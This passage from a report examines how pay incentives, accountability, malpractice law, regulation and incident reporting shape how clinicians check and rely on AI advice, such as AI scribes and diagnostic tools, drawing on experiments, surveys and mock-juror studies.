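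In the first two of the five experiments, which offered no reward for accuracy, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%. In the other three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined. The table covers the participants who had access to AI.

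| How the experiment presented advice and stakes | Correct, without stakes | Correct, with stakes | Declined, without stakes | Declined, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, stakes explained once | 10% | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| Advice on request, reminder of stakes at every question | 11% | 16% | 2% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically, reminder at every question | 7% | 14% | 1% | 7% |

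Having money at stake raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points in each experiment. With money at stake, people also asked for advice less often where it was optional, from 5.4 to 4.9 times out of six in one experiment and from 5.3 to 4.5 in the other. Even so, people with AI and money at stake did much worse than people without AI, who answered 27% to 33% of the questions correctly with or without money at stake.

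Under this pay rule, it makes sense to answer only when a person is more than 50% sure. In the last experiment, people with AI and money at stake got 14% of the questions right, declined to answer 7% and got 79% wrong. Under the pay rule, they lost an average of 39 cents over the six questions, while people without AI lost about 4 cents.

Participants probably didn't realise how badly they were doing. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with access to AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, about twice the rating of people without AI. Anyone that confident has good reason to answer, whatever the stakes. In the checking model, they were acting on a value of *e* that was far too low, and raising *L* can only partly make up for that.

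The experiment exaggerates the benefit of doubting AI because the AI's advice was almost always wrong. If a tool is usually right, a reward that makes people ignore advice in general could make them less accurate. Holstein and colleagues saw some sign of this risk on images where the AI was usually more accurate than people, where the targeted bonus reduced the share who simply accepted its answer from 73% to 52%. Accuracy on those images rose anyway, possibly because many of the supposedly independent answers were copies of the AI's.

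Not every experiment has found that paying for accuracy helps. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a test in which paid raters did a judging task with or without AI assistance, and some could earn a bonus for accuracy. The bonus did not significantly raise their overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance. It may have improved performance on harder examples, but that result was only just significant (*p* = .049). Assistance that provided search results and evidence made raters more accurate when there was no bonus, but made no significant difference when there was one.

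Marcoccia and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied the accuracy of an AI assistant. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated this pattern.

Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Anyone who keeps tracing a maze will eventually find out whether the AI's exit is right, so effort reliably improves accuracy. But trying harder doesn't help someone recall a film she has never seen; the most she can do is refuse to guess. Holstein and colleagues cite an earlier study of online work by Ho and colleagues, which found that performance pay raised quality only in tasks where extra effort made a difference. In the checking model, *d* is close to zero for tasks where effort doesn't help, and no realistic reward makes checking worthwhile.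 The raters may have had a task like this, or they may already have been doing their best without a bonus.

Clinical tasks vary in the same way. A physician can compare a drafted dose with the prescription in a few seconds, and paying for accuracy could plausibly get her to do so. Payment would help much less when a junior doctor has to judge an AI's diagnosis of a disease she has never encountered. A colleague to ask or a better display of the evidence would help her more.

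### Having to answer for a decision

In these experiments, accountability means that people expect to have to explain or justify what they did, whether or not money or punishment is involved. In the checking model, it raises *L* because a missed error now also brings embarrassment.

People can be careless when they aren't held accountable. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a flight simulation with 80 students, who took part for course credit. They steered, tracked their position on a map and watched a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when to respond to an event. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always accurate.

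The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while those working without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Blind faith in the aid can't explain this, because the students underestimated how often its instructions were right (they thought about 82% of the time, and the true figure was 94%) and had a correct reading on the same screen. They had little to lose. Students with the aid also responded correctly to more events overall than those without it (88.7 against 83.7 out of 100), so relying on it wasn't a bad strategy for someone who wanted a decent score with little effort.

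Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Marcoccia and colleagues see a parallel with their own finding that people paid for accuracy overrode the AI more often.

The effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. A clinician who must account for accuracy has more reason to check the AI's advice, because a missed error would count against her. If she must account for how quickly she works, she has less reason to check, because checking takes time. If she must account for each departure from the AI's advice, agreeing with it protects her in the same way as the bonus *b*. Hospitals often impose all three demands at once. A manager who tells staff they are "fully accountable" for AI-assisted decisions, but discusses only waiting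 times with them, has probably made them accountable for speed.

A later experiment supports the idea that accountability helps most when the automation is poor. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a simulated combat task in which 52 undergraduates identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors only if they were not held accountable. With so few students split between four conditions, this is weak evidence on its own.

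The results with professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But the researchers found afterwards that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation had checked it more and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had reported a similar pattern among students and commercial pilots in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996).

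This second result is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that hospitals should make clinicians feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more, without the feeling causing the checking. The part of the experiment that could show cause and effect found no significant benefit, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes and an experimenter's instructions add little. The same may well be true of physicians and nurses.

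*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) studied accountability for checking separately from accountability for results. Its six experiments had 1,370 participants, including 160 service employees from various industries. People with little accountability for monitoring AI-written material became more complacent and approved more false statements, especially when the task was complex or the workload heavy. Complacency led to fewer errors of commission when people were accountable for the outcome of their work than when they were not.

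Le and Kunz define complacency as intentionally neglecting to check AI output, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Many clinicians who miss an error do check the output, but not carefully enough or in the wrong place. Accountability can discourage deliberate neglect more easily than it can prevent lapses of attention. The workload finding is still relevant to hospitals, because it suggests that leaving nobody responsible for checking is most dangerous when staff are busiest.

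A penalty also adds to *L* only in proportion to the chance that someone discovers the error. If the hospital traces one in ten missed errors back to the clinician, a penalty that she weighs at 50 adds only 5 to *L*. A penalty of 10 would add the same amount if the hospital could trace half of the errors, and it would give staff less reason to hide their mistakes.

### Would clinicians respond in the same way?

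Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, came closest to testing clinicians' pay and AI advice together. They recruited 120 medical students in China and gave each of them 20 questions from the national licensing examination's question bank. Every question described a patient and offered five drugs, of which exactly one was right, but students could prescribe two. They answered first without help and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4. Students fell into three groups of 40:

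- A flat fee of 3 yuan for each question, whatever the answer.
- Pay for volume, at 2 yuan for one drug and 4 yuan for two.
- Pay for accuracy, from 6 yuan for the right drug alone down to nothing for two wrong ones.

Each answer also determined how much was donated to a children's charity. The donation represented the patient's interests and was largest when the student prescribed only the right drug.

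GPT-4's advice reduced the number of second, unnecessary drugs under all three schemes, with the largest reduction (62%) among students paid for accuracy. The share of answers that included the right drug rose by 17% to 37%, and it rose most among students on the flat fee. Under every scheme, about half of the students changed answers in response to the AI, so there is no obvious sign that pay altered their general willingness to listen to it.

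The study measured overtreatment and accuracy, not over-reliance. GPT-4 was right on about 74% of the questions in the wider bank, so students could gain a lot by following it, but some presumably also copied its mistakes. Average accuracy stays the same if one student switches from a right answer to a wrong one and another does the reverse. Testing whether accuracy pay made students more discerning would require comparing their responses to right and wrong advice under each payment scheme.

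Wang and colleagues suggest that policymakers could explore paying physicians for decisions that both agree with the AI's recommendations and serve patients' welfare. These two goals conflict whenever the AI is wrong, as it was on about a quarter of these questions. If the payer can tell which decisions are good for patients, it can reward those directly and doesn't need to reward agreement with the AI.

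Some trials pay clinicians for accuracy but offer everyone the same incentive. In *Evidence Is All You Need* (2024), 23 medical students and 7 resident physicians chose scans for patients, some with a language model's help. All received $50, and the more accurate half of each group earned another $10. The bonus gave participants some reason to try, but the trial can't show what effect it had because everyone was offered it.

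Incentives alone may not correct the mistakes radiologists make when they use AI predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays, under contracts that allowed the researchers to offer incentives. The study mainly compared the effects of giving radiologists different information, rather than different pay. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their average performance. The predictions helped when the AI was very confident and made performance worse when it was uncertain.

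Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors of reasoning. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, and they treated the predictions as independent of their own reading. But the AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so a faint shadow can mislead both, and their agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems. A radiologist who makes this mistake doesn't necessarily lack motivation. If she were paid more for accuracy, she might think longer about the case and still combine the evidence in the wrong way. She may need training or a different display, or the hospital may do better to let either the radiologist or the AI read a given case alone, as Agarwal and colleagues propose for most patients.

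The experiments with lay participants are useful mainly as a test of the mechanism. They show that over-reliance can respond to incentives, and that people who are paid for independent work may only pretend to do it. Clinicians are unlikely to be immune to either effect. But the size of the effects would probably be different for clinicians, because lay participants classifying blurry photographs have almost nothing else at stake, so a few pence can account for most of *L*.

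A physician already has a lot to lose if she harms a patient. In the model, when *L* is 100, checking is worthwhile once the tool is wrong in more than 3.3% of cases. Adding a reward of 5 for accuracy lowers that threshold only to 3.2%. By the same reasoning, a small bonus for agreeing with a tool that sets chemotherapy doses would rarely persuade her to stop checking it.

Small rewards could matter more in routine work, where a missed error rarely affects the person who missed it. An AI-drafted discharge letter may omit a change of medication, and the patient may fall ill weeks later under another doctor's care. If the physician who signed the letter expects to lose only 10 from such an error, a reward of 10 for accuracy would halve the error rate at which checking becomes worth her time, while a bonus of 5 for leaving drafts unchanged would instead double that rate.

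## Which way do malpractice law and regulation push?

A malpractice suit can cost a clinician far more than any of the bonuses in the experiments, so the law could be a strong incentive to check AI output, but also to agree with it. In experiments, mock jurors judge physicians more harshly for rejecting correct AI advice than for accepting wrong advice, but nobody has measured how much this changes what clinicians do. American and European rules on AI mostly bind hospitals and affect clinicians only indirectly.

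### How a lawsuit reaches the clinician

A patient who sues for malpractice must show that the physician owed her a duty of care, breached it, and injured her as a result. In American trials, a jury usually decides after hearing rival experts. German courts appoint their own expert, whose opinion often decides the case, according to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Only a fraction of American malpractice lawsuits reach a jury. Many more settle, and the two sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

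A physician's insurer normally pays malpractice damages, but the physician still loses time and sleep over the lawsuit. In the United States, the payment also goes on her record in a federal database that hospitals check before they let her practise. In a survey of breast radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

Hospitals pass some of this pressure on. They are generally liable for the negligence of staff they employ, which includes most nurses, and they write their rules with that liability in mind. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who works on mock-jury experiments, said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that their results could help a hospital decide whether to buy an AI product, which workflow to require of its doctors and whether to settle a case.

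An AI tool also creates evidence. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions store the tool's findings permanently with the scan, so a patient's lawyer may later find one that the radiologist dismissed.

### What negligence law makes of AI advice

Negligence depends mainly on how the physician's conduct compares with what a competent colleague would have done, and much less on whether the AI was right. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) works through eight cases. The table arranges them by what the physician did and what kind of treatment the AI recommended, on the assumption that the right treatment always prevents injury and the wrong one always causes it.

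| The physician... | AI recommends standard care | AI recommends unusual care |
|---|---|---|
| accepts right advice | No injury, not liable | No injury, not liable |
| rejects right advice | Injury, probably liable | Injury, probably not liable |
| accepts wrong advice | Injury, probably not liable | Injury, probably liable |
| rejects wrong advice | No injury, not liable | No injury, not liable |

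The physician is probably liable in only two of the eight cases, and in both she departed from standard care and the patient was hurt. Price and colleagues concluded that the safest legal use of AI is as "a confirmatory tool" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*). They regarded this as a drawback, because a physician who ignores unusual but correct advice is safe from a lawsuit while her patient misses the better treatment. The table also shows that the law does little to make her question wrong advice that matches standard care.

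This could change if following AI becomes what competent physicians do. Courts often protect a physician who practises as a respectable minority of her peers do, so physicians who kept to older habits would probably still be protected for some time. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau warned in 2019 that the law might eventually push physicians to rely too much on AI. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* reports their concern that physicians would then lose the skill to notice the AI's errors.

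The eight cases apply better to choosing between two drugs than to reading a scan. No guideline states whether a particular scan shows a bleed, so the court has to decide whether a competent radiologist would have seen it. If an AI system marked the spot, it can seem that anyone should have seen the bleed.

Real verdicts would be the best guide, but Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that too few negligence cases involving medical AI had arisen to study. Researchers therefore still rely on mock jurors.

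### What mock jurors decide

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which American adults each read one version of a scenario about a physician treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or five times as much. The physician either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The analysis excluded about a third of participants, who had failed comprehension checks, leaving 1,356. Results were similar when everyone was included.

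Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. Higher ratings mean less blame:

| What the physician did | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
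| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In 2020, potential jurors scored a physician 1.22 points higher if she followed the AI's recommendation than if she overruled it, whether she gave the standard dose or the unusual one. They scored her only 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose rather than the unusual one. Agreement with the AI thus mattered more to them than standard care, although legal doctrine is mainly about standard care.

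The patient came to harm in every version, so whenever the physician accepted the AI's advice, that advice had been wrong. Tobia and colleagues point out that participants found the physician's decision most reasonable in the two versions where the physician accepted wrong advice. Participants were more forgiving of over-reliance than of under-reliance.

The pattern held in the American replication, but agreement raised ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as in 2020. Tacconelli and colleagues present this as a successful replication, which is fair for the order of the ratings. The smaller effect matters more to a physician deciding how much legal protection agreement would give her. Among German adults, agreement raised ratings by 0.30 points for the standard dose and by almost nothing for the unusual one.

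Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German physicians, because in Germany a medical expert in effect decides such cases. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated rejecting standard advice (5.31) below accepting it (6.03). They rated accepting unusual advice about as highly as accepting standard advice. All worked at academic hospitals, and they may have had less forensic experience than court-appointed experts.

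Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied missed diagnoses. In their 2025 experiment, which Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes, more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist who had overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. They also judged one who had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. For the brain bleed, the share who sided with the patient depended on what they heard about AI:

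| What participants heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Bernstein calls the extra blame for missing what the AI found an "AI penalty". With roughly 260 people in each group, the drop from 56% to 50% when the AI also missed the bleed could easily be due to chance, but the drop to a third is too large for that. He suggests that people think of AI as "magic" until they learn its error rate. That explanation makes sense for a radiologist who contradicted the AI, but it is less convincing for one who agreed with it. In that case, the error rate may instead have persuaded participants that the bleed was hard to see.

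In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's group then varied how the radiologist worked. The 282 participants read about the same missed bleed, which the AI had flagged. Of those told that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those told that he had read it first without the AI and then again with it. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the 52.9% figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist without any AI.

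The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so the second reading protected only the radiologist. A first reading without the AI may well help real patients, because the radiologist forms an opinion before the software can influence it. But it takes longer, and if a hospital requires it mainly for legal protection, radiologists may rush the first reading just to document it. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether a double read reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

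All these participants read a short description alone, online, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors. The experiments are better evidence of the relative blame people assign to different decisions than of how often a physician would lose in court.

### Rules for hospitals

A 2024 federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, bars American hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funds from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". The term covers AI as well as paper flowcharts. Since May 2025, these providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. A provider that refuses to comply can ultimately lose its federal funding.

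The rule gives a hospital a reason to want its clinicians to disagree with AI systems sometimes. If a risk score underestimates how ill Black patients are, a nurse who always follows it exposes the hospital to a complaint. But she will know to be sceptical of the score only if the hospital has found the problem and told her.

Medicare has a weaker requirement. Hospitals must attest each year that they have assessed themselves against the SAFER guides, a set of checklists for using electronic health records safely. For 2026 they must use all eight guides in the 2025 edition. A hospital that can't attest fails Medicare's programme for electronic records and loses three-quarters of that year's increase in its payment rates. But hospitals only have to complete the assessment, not adopt every practice the guides recommend, so the requirement has the same weakness as paying a physician for signatures.

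The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating how carefully people check AI. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though each country decides to what extent it fines public bodies, which run many of Europe's hospitals.

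None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Many ambient scribes may fall outside both groups.

The Act's approach to automation bias also looks optimistic. Awareness is the easiest thing for a hospital to provide, for example through a slide in a training course, but the 2010 review of automation research found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias. The duty to give overseers "support" could do more if regulators interpret it to include enough time to check the AI's output.

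### Do clinicians agree defensively or avoid AI?

Many clinicians expect the law to make them agree with AI even when they doubt it, and the mock-juror results show that they would have a reason to agree. A British radiologist interviewed for *The 'Wild West' of Medicine* (Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson, 2025) described a colleague in another specialty who saw that an AI system had reported a brain haemorrhage and would not accept the radiologist's view that there was none. The colleague insisted that the radiologist phone a specialist at another hospital in the middle of the night to confirm the radiologist's reading. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors discussing AI in psychiatry worried about their legal position if they disagreed with a tool.

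It is harder to say how much of this caution comes from AI. Suppose that losing a lawsuit would cost a radiologist 100, ordering an unnecessary repeat scan costs her 5, and every missed bleed leads to a suit. If she dismisses a flag and is wrong, take her chance of losing as 75%, the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient. She should then dismiss it only if she puts the chance of a bleed below

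5/(5 + 75) = 6.25%

Without the AI penalty, her chance of losing would be 56% and the threshold would be 5/(5 + 56), or 8.2%. The penalty changes her decision only when her estimate lies between the two thresholds. If one missed bleed in ten led to a suit, the thresholds would be 40% with the penalty and 47% without it. That gap is wider but still affects a minority of cases. With these invented numbers, ordinary fear of being sued accounts for most of her caution, and she would have that fear without any AI.

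The rival claim that liability makes clinicians avoid AI follows from Price and colleagues' argument, because a tool is less useful if its unusual advice is legally risky to accept. But Tobia and colleagues found that mock jurors did not clearly favour physicians who rejected unusual advice, and concluded that the law might even encourage the use of AI. Their experiment did not include a physician working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would face less legal risk without the tool.

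Bernstein's first experiment included a radiologist without AI, and it suggests that avoiding AI is a poor legal strategy if the tool is good. Suppose a radiologist would miss 100 bleeds over a career without AI and lose 56 lawsuits. Suppose also, unfavourably for her, that an AI tool would flag every bleed she still missed when using it. She would lose 75% of those cases, so the tool would lower her legal risk if it prevented more than about a quarter of her misses. The calculation would be less favourable if a stored AI flag made patients more likely to sue.

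Adoption figures are also evidence against widespread avoidance of AI. The share of American physicians who used AI in their practice nearly doubled between 2023 and 2026, while the law on medical AI remained unsettled. Most of that use was for text, though, so physicians could still be avoiding diagnostic tools for legal reasons. When staff at one British hospital turned off stroke-detection software, a radiologist interviewed by Ganesh and colleagues said it was because nobody had consulted them before the software was introduced.

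Both claims can be true of the same physician. If the AI recommends one more scan, agreeing is the cautious choice, and a lawyer would probably recommend it. But if the AI recommends five times the usual dose of chemotherapy, legal doctrine favours the usual dose. Physicians are therefore most likely to agree defensively with alerts and image readers, and to avoid tools that recommend unusual treatment. No one has measured either response in practice, which would require comparing how clinicians respond to the same AI advice under stricter and looser liability rules.

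### Should the clinician who signs be responsible?

Clinicians mostly accept that they should be held responsible when they use AI tools. Nearly all of the 22 people whom Ganesh and colleagues interviewed, most of them radiologists, radiation oncologists or researchers, said that the clinician using the tool bears ultimate responsibility, by which they typically meant whoever signed or acted on the report. Focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, reported by Medical Economics, largely agreed. Radiologists were more divided in a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites. Of the respondents, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

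There are good arguments for the traditional rule. The clinician has met the patient and can notice things that are missing from the software's data. If the physician, the hospital and the vendor share responsibility, each may assume that another is checking. In Le and Kunz's experiments, people approved more false statements when they had little accountability for monitoring. The rule is also fair in principle, because negligence law excuses a physician for an error that no competent colleague would have caught.

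Critics answer that the person who signs can take the blame for a system she barely controls. Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, and Ganesh and colleagues consider it a real risk for clinicians. The algorithm that recommends home physiotherapy without knowing about the patient's stairs is a mild example, since a physician could at least ask about them. *Leveraging law and ethics* describes a much worse one involving Practice Fusion, which sold software for patient records. In 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to resolve allegations that it had taken kickbacks from 14 drug manufacturers. In return, according to the Department of Justice, it had let companies influence alerts in ways meant to increase prescriptions of their products. Even a physician who read such an alert carefully could not have known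 who had paid for it.

Penalizing a physician for an error that her checks can't find doesn't improve safety, because no penalty can make a check find it. The penalty only moves the cost of the mistake to her from the company that could have prevented it.

The legal excuse for undetectable errors is also less reliable than it sounds, because a jury learns that the patient had a bleed before it decides whether the radiologist should have seen it. Contracts can make matters worse. Medical Economics notes that vendor agreements can shift liability long before a case reaches court. A hospital that has promised to cover a vendor's losses has less power to make the vendor fix the product.

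It seems most sensible to hold clinicians responsible for errors they could have found in the time they had, such as a wrong dose in a drafted note, and to hold hospitals and vendors responsible for the rest. A patient can already sue a hospital directly for failing to take reasonable care in choosing and supervising its medical staff, and a court might extend this to AI tools. It would often be hard to decide which errors a clinician could have found, because a vendor will argue that an attentive reader would have noticed any error.

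Hospitals have often not decided who should watch for errors that develop slowly. The people Ganesh and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether departments, a central group or an outside body should monitor a tool's accuracy over time. One American radiologist said that his hospital lacked the resources to do this and that it trusted vendors to report accuracy. If a tool gradually got worse, the first person held responsible could be a radiologist who had signed a report without ever seeing the tool's error rate.

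## What gets staff to report faults and suggest improvements?

A hospital that doesn't monitor an AI tool closely depends on its staff to report faults, but they report very few. They may not recognise that the AI was at fault, or they may fear blame. Reporting also takes time, and often nothing visibly changes afterwards. A hospital can make reporting quicker, protect people who report and tell them what happened next. It can also reward reports, but paying for each one could produce more reports without making patients safer.

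### How many faults go unreported

AI scribes make many errors that staff could report. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes at MedStar Health, an American hospital group. Researchers and medical residents acted out 11 scripts based on real visits, and the residents then looked for mistakes in the draft notes. They found errors in 31 of the 44 drafts. There were 127 in total, or nearly three per draft across all 44, and 88 were omissions, such as a failure to record which ear the physician had examined. Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors to notice, because the physician has to remember what is missing.

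Physicians at UC Davis Health found fewer problems in real notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues had physicians in a pilot programme rate 356 drafts from their own clinics. About two-thirds had no problems, 11.5% contained something the AI had made up, and 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. The physicians usually rated a draft several hours after the visit, so they may have forgotten details that the scribe left out. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 notes the scribe wrote during the two-month pilot contained a potentially serious error.

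Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, examined how often physicians comment on such errors. At the University of California, San Francisco, users of one scribe could type comments about a note in the app. They did so for 467 of 50,123 visits (0.93%), and 390 comments remained after the researchers removed those unrelated to safety. If 5.3% of the drafts for all 50,123 visits also had a potentially serious error, that would be about 2,700 drafts, or seven for every remaining comment. This comparison is rough because the two hospitals may have used different scribes. But many of the 390 comments concerned wording or layout, so the true gap could well be wider.

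The comments also came from only 55 of the 470 physicians, one of whom left 151. Dai and colleagues found a cluster of complaints about sleep medicine that seemed to come mostly from one sleep specialist. The scribe may have been just as bad in other specialties where nobody complained.

Formal safety reports can miss AI altogether. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national hospital system for American veterans, which its Office of Inspector General (OIG) audits. For VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), inspectors found no mention of AI when they searched a safety reporting system that receives about 180,000 reports a year. Staff were using two AI chat tools at the time to draft notes and summarise care. The reporting system had no category for AI, and nobody could tell afterwards which notes AI had helped to write, so the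 empty search doesn't show that the tools harmed no one.

### One invented diagnosis, from draft to fix

One of the UC Davis scribe drafts wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and the physician rated the potential harm at 4 out of 5. If a physician signs such a note, other clinicians may rely on it for years.

The table follows 1,000 errors of this kind through a hospital's reporting system. The percentages are invented.

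| Step | Share that gets through | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| The physician notices the error | 50% | 500 |
| She reports it as well as correcting it | 2% | 10 |
| Whoever sorts the reports recognises a scribe fault | 50% | 5 |
| The hospital sends the vendor enough detail to investigate | 60% | 3 |

Complacency reduces reporting because staff don't report faults they haven't noticed. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs MedStar's human factors research centre, describes simulations in which physicians received AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it.

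Deleting the word "diabetes" from a note takes a few seconds and protects the patient. Reporting the error takes longer and mainly benefits other physicians' patients, so many physicians will reasonably correct the note and not report the error. But time can't be the whole explanation. The 31 UC Davis physicians had all volunteered for the pilot and agreed to rate drafts, and the project team asked each to rate 20. Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds, not counting the time to read the draft. Despite repeated reminders, they rated a median of 11 drafts.

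The others may have doubted that their ratings would change anything. *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* cites limited feedback, a culture of blame and workload as reasons nurses report too few incidents of all kinds. Written forms may also put people off. *Nurse and Other Healthcare Managers' Experiences and Recommendations for Patient Incident Reporting* cites research in which nurses preferred reporting orally to writing, so a hospital could let them dictate reports.

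An AI error may be reported or classified as something else. If an error in an AI draft gets into the signed note, the person who reports it may never have seen the draft. A nurse who finds that a patient has received an unnecessary diabetes drug will probably report a medication error. The VA's patient safety lead for AI told inspectors that a manager might classify an incident by what happened to the patient and never identify the AI's part in it. MedStar's reporting system lets staff flag AI, but Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else. According to *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software and Shortcomings in Report*, the people who process reports are often unit managers, whose many other duties may leave them no time to investigate.

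**Reporting faults to the vendor.** A vendor can do little with a report that states only that a note was wrong. *From model failure to system harm* proposes that a report on an AI fault should identify the product and version, the input, the output, how the user responded and what happened next. A physician between appointments won't type all that. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians about electronic records, suggests building a reporting function into the record, which could attach a screenshot and technical details.

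The vendor also needs a reason to act, since its contract may protect it from liability. Ratwani says vendors of electronic records typically have this protection. A hospital could require its scribe vendor to investigate serious faults by a deadline and make part of the fee depend on meeting it.

The hospital should tell the physician who reported a fault whether the vendor found and fixed the cause. Replying takes the hospital very little effort and shows her that the report was worth her time. The hospital should tell her colleagues too, because a physician who silently corrects an invented diagnosis leaves everyone else thinking that the scribe doesn't invent them. A short monthly list of confirmed faults could make people check more carefully, even before the vendor fixes anything.

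A scribe can make the same mistake with many patients, so one good report may be enough to expose it. If each occurrence has a probability *r* of reaching the vendor in usable form, the vendor first hears of the fault after an average of 1/*r* occurrences. In the table, *r* is 0.3%, so an average of about 333 patients get the invented diagnosis in their drafts by the time the vendor hears of it. If physicians noticed every error, that number would fall to 167. Persuading them to report 10% of the errors they notice, instead of 2%, would reduce it from 333 to 67.

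This calculation assumes that every physician is equally likely to report. At the San Francisco hospital, a fault that affected only the 415 physicians who never commented could have continued indefinitely. Recruiting one willing reporter in each department might therefore achieve more than a general appeal to all staff.

### What hospitals are advised to do

Sittig and Singh's *Recommendations to ensure safety of AI in real-world clinical care* (2025; first published online in November 2024) is based on expert opinion, earlier research and experience with other health software. Its recommendations include testing tools under real conditions, having a committee of experts oversee them, training clinicians, keeping an inventory of AI systems, and preparing to switch off any that malfunction (UTHealth Houston, *New guidance for ensuring AI safety in clinical care published in JAMA*, 2024).

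Two of these recommendations would help with the diabetes error. The person sorting reports can use an inventory to look up whether the clinic used a scribe, and which one. With a plan for switching the scribe off, the hospital can respond to a dangerous fault immediately, without waiting for the vendor.

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* includes "voluntary, blinded reporting" of AI-related safety events as one of its seven elements. The guidance was issued jointly by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies. CHAI (2025) announced it on 17 September 2025. Under the guidance, a hospital records these events in its existing incident system. It then sends details, without identifying itself or the patient, to an independent body such as a Patient Safety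 Organization, a federally listed group that collects confidential reports.

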